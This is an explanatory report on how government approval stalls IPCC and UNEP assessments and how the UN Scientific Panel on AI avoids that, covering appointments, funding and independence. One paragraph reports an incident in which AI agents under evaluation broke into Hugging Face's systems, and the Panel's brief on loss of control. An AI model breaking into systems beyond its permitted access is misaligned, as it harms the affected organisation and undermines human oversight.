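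## How government approval stalls scientific assessments of climate and the environment

Governments that disagree about rules sometimes try to agree on the evidence first. They have done this for climate change since 1988, through a panel whose summaries its member governments must approve. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs a similar review for the wider environment. The UN Panel on AI is a similar body, although governments gave it more independence.

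Approval can fail in three ways. Governments may fail to agree on any text, as happened with UNEP's review in 2025. They may agree too late to inform the decision the text was meant for, which is the main risk for the next climate assessment. Or they may finish on time by deleting or softening whatever one of them disliked.

### How the IPCC produces a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member governments, assesses published research but does none of its own. Volunteer scientists carry out the assessments in cycles that usually last five to seven years. Each cycle produces three main reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (cutting emissions), followed by a synthesis. The full reports are very long, so most officials rely on a much shorter summary for policymakers.

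| Stage | Who decides | How a government can delay or weaken the work |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Governments, by consensus, from a draft by experts | Remove a topic or term before the authors start |
| Timetable and budget | Governments, by consensus | Withhold agreement, without disputing any science |
| Authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the IPCC's elected scientific leaders select | Nominate few people or none; it cannot veto other nominees |
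| Drafts | The authors, after comments from experts and governments | Ask for longer reviews; send comments that authors must consider but need not accept |
| Summary | Governments, line by line, with authors in the room | Object to a sentence until the others change or drop it |
| Full report | Authors write it; governments accept it as a whole | Refuse to accept it; it cannot edit the text |

At an approval session, the summary appears on a screen one sentence at a time, and the chair asks whether any government objects. Small groups of delegates and authors then work on the disputed sentences. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the full report, which makes it hard for a government to insert a false statement. Removing a true statement is much easier, because an omission seldom contradicts the report.

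The March 2023 session for the last cycle's synthesis report ended two days late. Quartz described the arguments using the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the plenary sessions. Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Norway weakened some language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove the figures for the emissions cuts needed to keep warming to 1.5°C, though it accepted the same figures in a chart.

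Disputes over wording can start years before a report is finished, at the outline stage. After a session in Hangzhou in February 2025, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained that working documents had lost important scientific terms. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reported that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted phrases such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels". Authors can still cover a subject that the outline does not name, but they probably have less reason to give it much space.

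### Six sessions without a timetable

The IPCC's seventh assessment began in July 2023. By December 2026, three years and five months later, governments had still not decided when its three main reports would come out. In the six earlier cycles, they took between seven months and just under two years to decide, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff.

The argument is about the global stocktake, which reviews the world's progress under the Paris Agreement every five years. The next one ends at the COP33 climate summit in November 2028 and will inform countries' next emissions targets. One side wants all three reports finished by then, while the other wants the reports on impacts and mitigation to follow in 2029.

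In Istanbul in January 2024, governments agreed that the IPCC's synthesis report would appear in 2029, but left the dates of the three main reports open. In Sofia that summer, most countries wanted all three finished by mid-2028. Three people who were there told Civillini (2024), for *IPCC’s input into key UN climate review at risk*, that China, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and South Africa opposed this deadline with Kenya's support. Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, said her country did not want to frustrate the process, but feared that a tight schedule would produce a report that was neither comprehensive nor robust.

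The IPCC's Hangzhou session in February 2025 ended more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Governments approved the report outlines and a budget for the year, but no timetable. In Lima that October, the scientists in charge of the reports offered a compromise with longer reviews, which would have moved approval of the impacts report to July 2028 and the mitigation report to September. The governments that wanted a slower schedule did not accept it. Many delegates in Lima worried that governments were micromanaging the IPCC's scientific leadership, according to IISD, which publishes the Bulletin.

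The timetable was not on the original agenda for the IPCC's Bangkok session in March 2026. Governments added it on the first day, then failed to agree on how to resolve the dispute. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that only 106 of the 195 members sent representatives, so the IPCC can reach a consensus with nearly half its members absent.

These postponements did little immediate harm. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, told Carbon Brief that the competing schedules were the same in the early years, so authors could keep working on one-year budgets. The schedules diverge in 2027, when different dates would require different meetings and reviews, so he wanted a decision by the end of 2026. That made the October session in Addis Ababa the last regular opportunity.

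Delegates there considered seven proposals and cut them to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four with their dates.

| Proposal | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Finished before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientists' compromise from Lima | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| A slightly later version | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three, the last by a few weeks |
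| An intermediate schedule | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| A schedule based on Saudi and Indian submissions | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |

Under all four schedules, the physical science report would be ready by May 2028, so the dispute is about the other two reports, which cover the damage climate change does and how countries can cut emissions. Those two bear more directly on what governments should do. Neither would be ready under any of the schedules before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Matti Goldberg, a former official at the UN climate secretariat, told Carbon Brief that some governments might then complain that they had too little time to consider such a long report.

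At the Addis Ababa session, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus favoured 2029, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026), which relied on the Bulletin's reporting. Yemen and Tunisia sought a compromise. When the session overran, delegates from some of the poorest countries had to go home, and Skea suspended it so that the rest would not decide without them. Governments had not approved a budget for 2027 either. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session described the result as a serious funding crisis.

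The session resumed online on 1 December and ended early on the 4th. Governments agreed on a budget of about 10 million Swiss francs for 2027 but deferred the timetable to their next meeting, in Singapore in March. A French diplomatic source told reporters that the countries that wanted a slower timetable had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They gave way after China joined the majority, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. China may have shifted only on the budget, since Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) still listed it among the countries resisting the 2028 deadline.

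Under the compromise, governments postponed funding for some of the meetings that the main reports depend on, according to UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań* (2026). The IPCC said in its press release that work on all the planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called this claim optimistic and even "misleading", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said the work would continue, but under very difficult conditions.

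Skea's deadline has almost certainly passed. If he was right about it, the countries that want the impacts and mitigation reports in 2029 may get their way just by continuing to object, without persuading the majority or having to dispute any scientific finding.

### Is the case for more time a good one?

Countries that favor a slower schedule mainly argue that developing countries have fewer scientists and officials, who need more time to publish research and review drafts. The 2021 physical science report drew more than 78,000 review comments, and a small ministry can't read three such reports at once. India objects to calling its preferred schedule a delay.

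Both proposed schedules have precedents. The fifth assessment took 72 months from the start of the cycle to the last of the three main reports, and the schedule based on Saudi and Indian submissions would take the same time. The scientists' compromise would take 62 months, about the same as the fourth assessment's 61. Saint Kitts and Nevis has pointed out that the current cycle includes fewer special reports than the sixth did, which leaves more time for the main ones.

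But the groups of least developed countries and small island states, whose governments have some of the smallest delegations, want the reports in 2028. If the faster schedule mainly harmed countries with few experts, more of them would probably oppose it. Zambia suggested keeping the deadline and helping such countries directly, with guaranteed support, briefings before plenary sessions and no overlapping government reviews. Tina Stege, the Marshall Islands' climate envoy, said the countries favouring a slower schedule had dismissed every proposal on inclusion, according to The New Indian Express' *UN climate panel fails to agree date for global warming update*.

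Several of the countries asking for more time produce a lot of oil, gas or coal, and would face more pressure at the stocktake if a new mitigation report were available. Kenya does not fit that description, so the argument about inclusion can't be only a cover for fossil fuel interests. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns about diversity. That seems the fairest reading, and it helps explain why the dispute is hard to end, because governments that simply want a delay can use an argument that others make sincerely.

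The United States has had little to do with the deadlock. It stayed away from the Hangzhou session, as Dawn reported, and on 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the country's withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other international organisations. This removed a government hostile to the IPCC's work from the negotiations, but the remaining governments still could not agree. American scientists can still serve as authors if an observer organisation nominates them.

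### The Global Environment Outlook

UNEP's Global Environment Outlook covers climate change, loss of nature, land degradation and pollution. Governments approved a summary of the sixth edition in 2019. A group of 287 scientists from 82 countries wrote the seventh edition. Government delegates met in Nairobi in October 2025 to go through its summary line by line, but they could not agree on a text.

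That December, Robert Watson, who co-chaired the assessment and had once chaired the IPCC, told the BBC that the United States had not attended the meeting until the very end, when its officials joined remotely and said they could not agree with most of the report. He said they objected to its findings on climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies. Press reports also named Saudi Arabia and Russia among the objectors. Watson said a few countries had "hijacked" the process. He was a party to the dispute, so his description of the other side calls for some caution.

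UNEP published the full assessment in December 2025 without a summary approved by governments. The scientists had refused to weaken their conclusions, so the public got them unchanged. But officials have no short version endorsed by their own governments, and the governments that objected can truthfully say they never accepted the assessment.

The case also shows that a government can block a summary by doing very little. According to Watson, the United States missed nearly all of the discussion, so the other delegates could not find out which changes would satisfy it. IPCC authors have usually had a better idea of what governments want. These governments may argue about a sentence for hours, but they have so far approved a summary for each of the main assessment reports.

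### What approval does to the text

Government approval usually makes an IPCC summary longer. In *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts with final versions and found that the text grew by 17–53% across recent assessment reports. The text became shorter in politically sensitive cases where governments could not reach consensus.

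In one summary tracked through every stage of revision, most changes came before the approval session, when the authors responded to governments' written comments. These changes mainly made the summary clearer, more rigorous and better explained. During the session, governments and authors focused more on policy relevance, adding examples and the finer points of expert judgement. Some but not all summaries became easier to read during government review and approval.

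This is evidence against the idea that diplomats mostly cut text. However, one of the researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the IPCC's working group on impacts, so the team was partly assessing a process he had helped to run. Word counts are also a poor measure of softening, because a government can weaken a finding by adding a qualification, which makes the text longer.

The best-documented cuts come from the mitigation report that governments approved in Berlin in 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had removed almost 75% of the summary's text on that subject. He wrote that they would approve only content that made no government uncomfortable, which meant losing nearly all the explanations and examples. These remained in the full chapter. Governments also removed figures that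 grouped countries' emissions by income, a sensitive subject for fast-growing economies because such groupings can affect who is expected to cut emissions.

Some of the report's own authors thought the governments' objections to the figures had some merit. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha argued in *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (2014) that scientists' choices about how to group and present data can have political consequences. Charts that group countries by income and by region may be equally accurate but suggest that different countries should act. The deletions therefore can't all be put down to politics overriding science.

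The two sets of findings are largely consistent. Approval seems to improve most of a summary but remove material from the parts where governments' interests conflict most, which may be the parts negotiators most need. Researchers can measure these changes by comparing drafts with approved summaries, but they can't easily measure what authors leave out of the first draft because they expect a government to object. The published comparisons therefore probably understate the effect.

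### What approval is worth

The main defence of government approval is that governments find it hard to disown statements they have approved. According to the German news agency dpa in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026), findings that governments have adopted count as a factual basis that all of them recognise. Negotiators can then argue about what to do without first establishing that the problem exists.

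The first global stocktake, in 2023, offers some support. Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC scientists took part in the stocktake's workshops and objected when countries made arguments that contradicted IPCC reports. He thought this helped establish that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal. Governments later called for a transition away from fossil fuels. Many other things influenced that decision, but the scientists could point to findings that the governments in the room had already approved.

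Governments can still back away from a report after approving its summary. In October 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" that report. The United States had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Approval had made it harder for the four governments to deny the findings, so they objected to the word "welcome" instead, but it had not made them willing to act on the findings.

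The defence of line-by-line approval also depends on the reports being finished in time. If the impacts and mitigation reports miss the 2028 stocktake, negotiators will still have UNEP's annual reports on emissions and adaptation, updates from the International Energy Agency and studies by charities. Some of these are very good, but a reluctant country can dismiss them more easily because governments have not approved them line by line. Hare fears that using them would also make it easier to bring in weaker sources.

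In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reports some countries have delayed approving the IPCC budget*, Daniela Schmidt, a former IPCC coordinating lead author, suggested that perhaps the panel should break the deadlock by declaring that most governments agree and naming those that block. The IPCC's governing principles already allow something close to this. Governments must make every effort to reach consensus, but if they fail, the panel can record the differing views on a report, or decide a matter of procedure under the World Meteorological Organization's regulations, which provide for votes.

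Governments have not settled the timetable by vote, probably because the losing side could withhold money or reject the eventual reports. But the case for unanimity is much weaker for a timetable than for a scientific finding. A finding that every government has approved is useful in later negotiations because none of them can easily deny it. Negotiators don't need to cite publication dates, so the IPCC would lose less by setting its dates by majority vote and keeping consensus for the science.

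## The scientific assessments of AI and the points where governments can block them

The UN Panel on AI publishes its findings without asking governments to approve them, so delegates cannot hold up individual sentences as they can at the IPCC. Governments chose this arrangement in 2025 after months of argument about how much control to keep. They still decide who sits on the Panel, how much money it has and whether it continues, and any of them can ignore its findings.

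### What the Assembly set up

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Their main task under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 is to write an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can set out the evidence on testing models before release, but they can't tell governments to require such testing. They may also publish thematic briefs when they see a need. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, but these briefings give governments no power over the text.

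The Secretary-General runs an open call for members and proposes a list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality.

The four-page resolution creates no plenary of governments to accept or edit the report. It also doesn't explain how members should settle disagreements, who should review their drafts, or how the UN would replace a member who resigned.

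### How the negotiators arrived at this design

Tony Oweke negotiated the resolution for a bloc of 134 developing countries and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. It also wanted more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed much more easily that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

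Governments could not agree on detailed principles for how the Panel should operate, so they adopted a vague resolution and left its rules of procedure open. The Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out those rules with no guidance from governments. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules.

Oweke took a side in the argument, and "tenuous" understates what his side demanded. Iran wanted more than that, declaring that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion*, which adds that other governments quietly agreed. Campaigners, academics and companies had little chance to hear these arguments, because the negotiators invited them only twice in eight months of talks, for a couple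 of hours each time.

Over successive drafts, governments gained more control over appointments but gave up a possible way to control the reports. In the first revision, an Independent Appointment Committee would have helped to choose the members, and the Panel would have reported twice a year to a "Plenary on AI". According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the second revision replaced the committee with the Secretary-General's list and the plenary with a yearly discussion in the General Assembly. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital-rights group, called this draft a "clear regression" because appointments had become more state-centric. But a standing plenary on AI might well have become a body like the one that approves IPCC summaries. The third revision added the limit of two members per nationality and the ban on UN staff, as Digital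 Watch reported.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an Advisory Council could amend the report's wording, with a two-thirds majority for each change. The council would have tried to approve the final report by consensus, but could have approved it by a two-thirds vote if necessary. This rule would have prevented a single member from blocking a report, but would have allowed a large bloc to rewrite one. If every UN member had held a seat, the developing countries' bloc would have had just enough votes to pass amendments by itself, which is a good reason for richer governments to prefer having no council.

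### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States let the Panel be created in August 2025, when the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. Less than six months later, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

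According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the American delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper that names the delegate as Lovelace, she also said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

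The first of these complaints does not fit the Panel well, because the Panel has no authority to regulate anything. The complaint about selection is stronger. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that ITU, UNESCO and the UN's own digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly then received a finished list with exactly as many names as places. But the list included two American nationals, the maximum for any country, according to IISD's *UN Secretary General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*.

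Ukraine's reason was different. Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who, he said, had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, Ukraine could not oppose one name without withholding support from the other 39. Neither Paraguay nor Tunisia gave a reason in the UN's summary.

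Most of the other speakers welcomed the appointments, and they often made requests as well. Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Cyprus, for the EU and 15 other states, including Ukraine, asked members to uphold the Panel's independence. China wanted capacity-building treated as a core issue, and Iran wanted the Panel to hear developing countries. Britain urged the 40 members to agree among themselves on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

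The votes and abstentions add up to 121, so 72 of the UN's 193 members, more than a third, did not take part. Their absence is poor evidence of opposition, because delegations may miss votes when they are short of staff, have lost their voting rights through unpaid dues, or want to avoid offending someone. Even if all 72 had joined the opponents, the list would have had 117 votes against 74, enough for a simple majority but short of two-thirds. Under a consensus rule, the American objection alone would have stopped it.

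### A report in twenty weeks

The members held their first meeting in March, met in person in Madrid in April and published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, twenty weeks after their appointment. They divided the work among seven groups covering subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and gave all members access to every group's drafts and meetings.

In Madrid the members discussed what to do if one of them disagreed with a conclusion so strongly that it held up the whole report. Bengio explained their answer to the Assembly in June, as recorded in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Each member would read the final text and either sign off or have a disagreement stated at the end. This allowed members to dissent without vetoing the majority's view, though nobody ended up using the procedure.

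The Panel nevertheless worked towards agreement, which affected the content. Its other co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, told the Assembly that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments should read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At the launch she said the members had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). So some pressure to soften the text remained even without governments, because scientists who want a joint statement also drop what they can't agree on, though presumably for different reasons from a government protecting its oil exports.

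The Panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also said that evidence of AI's effects may become clear too late for policymakers to act, because studies take months or years to carry out and publish. Bengio added in June that governments would have to accept this delay and weigh how much was at stake in each risk. Many governments also lack the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems themselves, so they depend on what developers tell them.

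### No recommendations

Several governments wanted the Panel to go further. At the June briefing Uruguay, again speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China said in its own statement that it hoped for practical and actionable recommendations. India had aligned itself with Uruguay's statement, but it asked for strict adherence to the mandate and warned against "policy prescription". Switzerland agreed that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role. Russia wanted the work to stay within the mandate and exclude military uses, and the United States did not speak.

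Bengio replied that the Panel made no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it. Ressa told the delegates that making policy was "your job". Their refusal to recommend policy complies with the resolution and probably protects the Panel, since a government could reject a recommendation without disputing any evidence. But it leaves a small ministry to work out what a warning about safeguards means for its own laws.

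The co-chairs are less restrained when they speak for themselves. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Ressa says the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Guterres urged leaders to act on the report "without delay". A government that suspects the Panel of wanting to regulate AI could easily quote these statements, though neither is a policy recommendation.

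On 21 September the Panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The main finding, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep control of AI agents, particularly as the agents become more capable and harder to monitor. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

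The brief came out as an "advance unedited version" two days before the Security Council met on AI. A body that needed governments to approve each sentence could hardly have assessed a summer incident by September, especially one that involved a leading American company. The drawback of this speed is that the briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Oweke notes. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. That suggestion comes close to exceeding the Panel's mandate, which is limited to non-military subjects, and a government that wanted to narrow the mandate could cite it.

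### Critics of the Panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not shown that it was independent of governments or industry. They found no account of how members decide what to include when they disagree. The report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry, but it gives no amounts or conditions and contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this was evidence of capture. Dignum had also sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism is unlikely to be hostile.

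They also had two complaints about the content. According to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, the Panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Yet the Panel's report presents a broad consensus and mentions only that "no member endorses every point", without identifying the points. The Panel also relied heavily on evidence from developers when describing what their systems can do, although it warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems. Some of that reliance is unavoidable, since outsiders have little access to the most capable models, but the Panel could still mark which findings depend on developers' evidence.

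Industry ties are a concern inside the membership too. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and the September brief was critical of OpenAI. But the report is more damaging because the Panel had not published the details outsiders would need to judge for themselves.

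The Panel has answered part of the criticism. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter its findings, but the September press release states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Ressa told the Assembly in June that members disclose conflicts of interest continuously, keep their discussions confidential and restrict access to meetings and documents. These safeguards may work well, but readers cannot check whether they do.

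Oweke writes that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office, and preferred to draw on expertise from across the UN. That office nevertheless now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the office and the scientific work because the office has its own policy mandate.

Their other proposals include a published method for reaching conclusions, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding so that no donor's money goes to a particular output. Most of these seem worth adopting. Publishing records of the members' deliberations is harder to judge, because a scientist from a country whose government punishes dissent may speak freely only if the discussion is private.

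### The International AI Safety Report and the OECD

Governments can comment on an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, but cannot veto its text. The report grew out of a British plan for a scientific review of advanced AI, which governments supported at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the review, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

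About 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominate experts to an advisory panel. The experts comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say over the content. A government can't remove a passage it dislikes, but it can argue against it or decline to back the edition.

The United States declined to back the second edition of the report in 2026, as Bengio confirmed when it appeared, although it had backed the first. Britain, China and the EU supported both. The report lost an important endorsement but still came out in time for the New Delhi summit. By contrast, objections at the approval stage left UNEP's 2025 assessment without an agreed summary.

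The Safety Report has its own weakness, because it depends on Britain to host its secretariat. A British government that lost interest could withdraw the secretariat without asking anyone, whereas the UN Panel would survive the departure of any single donor. The two also overlap. At the June briefing, Britain asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report, and Ressa replied that members had relied on and cited its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The Panel covers a wider range of subjects, including agriculture, education and jobs. On the dangers of advanced AI, however, the two reports share a chair and much of their evidence, so they do not independently confirm each other's findings.

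The OECD's nearest equivalent is a narrower set of trial indicators, published in June 2025, which rates AI systems on five-level scales in nine areas of human ability, such as language, problem-solving and social interaction. The indicators can help an education ministry judge which skills machines are acquiring. They are not a review of the evidence on risk, so they can't replace either of the other two assessments.

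### Where governments can still block the UN Panel

The table lists the remaining decisions. The last column matters because a government that wants to obstruct a body can usually block a decision more easily than it can win one.

| Decision | Who makes it | What one government can do | Result if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a report | The Panel's members | Criticise the report | Members are free to publish |
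| Funding | The UN and voluntary donors | Withhold its own money | Fewer meetings and less support |
| Working rules | The Panel's members | Ask for changes | Members improvise |
| The mandate, from September 2027 | The General Assembly | Propose narrower terms; call a vote | Unclear, but current members' terms continue |
| New members, by February 2029 | The Secretary-General and the Assembly | Oppose names; call a vote | The Panel has no members |
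| Use of findings, from May 2027 | Governments in the Global Dialogue | Object to wording that relies on them | The findings have no agreed status |

**Funding** is the most immediate weakness. The Assembly provided no new money for the secretariat, and the UN's existing resources are shrinking. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that the secretariat would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, including from technology firms. In his June briefing, Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings because the one in Madrid had been so productive. At the IPCC, governments must agree on a budget and a few of them can hold it up, whereas Germany can give money to the Panel without anyone else's consent. A slow decline is therefore more likely than a deadlock. Accepting money from industry is the obvious way to prevent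 that decline, but it would make criticism of the Panel's independence harder to answer.

**The working rules** are largely outside governments' control for now. Britain could only ask about them, which it did in February and again in June. Governments could gain more influence at the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference. The developing countries' bloc could then revive its request for a channel of guidance. If the Panel's members have published clear procedures by then, they will have a stronger case for being left alone.

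**Appointment** looked like the most dangerous stage in February 2026, but the majority of 117 to 2 is reassuring. The next round will be harder because all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, and the resolution neither staggers them nor mentions reappointment. A new Secretary-General will have to run another open call and propose a list in time. If the Assembly is late, the Panel will stop working without a vote to abolish it. The terms also end three weeks after the inauguration of the next American president, whose views on the subject nobody can yet know.

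A government could disrupt the 2029 appointments by objecting to individual names. In 2026 the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine's complaint about one expert affected only Ukraine's own vote. If delegations insisted on separate votes, rival governments could begin objecting to each other's nationals. The Secretary-General might then choose cautious candidates to avoid a dispute, and the Panel's reports could become milder even if no government edited them.

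### Does the deadlock disappear or move?

The point at which governments can block the Panel's work may shift from before publication to after it, because they have promised nothing about its findings. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva five days after the Panel warned about safeguards, and the co-chairs' areas of convergence included nothing on testing models or keeping them under control. No delegation had to dispute the science for this to happen. The meeting is weak evidence, though, because delegations had little time to read the report. South Korea had anticipated this problem and asked in June to see the report before the meeting.

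The second Dialogue will be a better test. It will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Panel's first full annual report is due in time for it. The co-chairs have to seek common understandings with governments, although their predecessors noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Governments that could not change the Panel's report can still object to a sentence in the common understandings that relies on it. Diplomats could then argue over wording after the report is published, rather than before publication as in the IPCC, and mostly without the scientists present.

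Governments can block the IPCC's work at two points. They can withhold approval of its findings, and they can obstruct the use of findings they have approved, as four of them did with the report on 1.5°C of warming. The UN Panel has no approval stage, so only the second point remains. It is therefore slightly too strong to say that the blocking point "moved", because the second point already existed under the IPCC.

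Without line-by-line approval, governments are less committed to the findings. A delegate who has accepted a finding line by line looks foolish denying it a year later, but an American delegate can truthfully say that the United States never accepted the Panel at all. A government can therefore obstruct at the later stage with less embarrassment than it would have faced under the IPCC's rules.

The Panel's independence helps the many countries that can't evaluate advanced models themselves. They can use a published report whether or not the United States or China agrees with it, and under the IPCC's procedure they might still be waiting for one. Independence helps much less with an agreement that binds the two leading AI powers, because both need to accept the evidence at some point. The scientists can state the problem publicly and on time, but either country can still refuse to accept their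 assessment as the basis for negotiation.

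## The questions on which governments disagree

Governments that accept the same evidence about AI can still want opposite policies. They disagree about whether any international body should have authority over AI, whether safety or development should come first, and how far human rights should limit what a state does at home. They also disagree about access to chips and models, binding rules and military use. The United States is in a minority on several of these questions, but the governments that side with it vary by question.

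Ministers stated many of their positions at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026, where they spoke in turn on the same subject. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* is an automatic transcript of that session and includes some interpreters' words, so its wording may differ slightly from what ministers said.

### Authority over AI

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated this position in New Delhi in February 2026 and at the Council in September 2026. According to the UN's record, the American delegate who opposed the UN Panel said she spoke "with sovereignty in mind". The United States also has a commercial reason to object, because American companies make many of the leading models and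 would bear much of the cost of any common rule, which other countries would help to write.

The United States does not reject every international arrangement that involves AI. In the same week of September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. His government also sent a delegation to Geneva, though not a senior one. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) refer to the "absence" of the United States, which is a slight overstatement, but they seem right to describe the country as peripheral to the meeting.

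Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, replied to the American argument in Geneva without naming the United States. She told "anyone who's questioning whether the UN is acting within its mandate" to look at the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. The Charter supports discussion of AI on those grounds, but it doesn't settle whether the UN should write rules for companies.

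China's industry minister called the UN the "primary channel" for governing AI, but wanted frameworks to be based on "broad international consensus", which would give China a veto. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia lead, asked for the UN to play a central role in coordinating development cooperation. In these statements, neither the minister nor the group called for a UN body that could inspect a Chinese developer or overrule a Chinese regulator.

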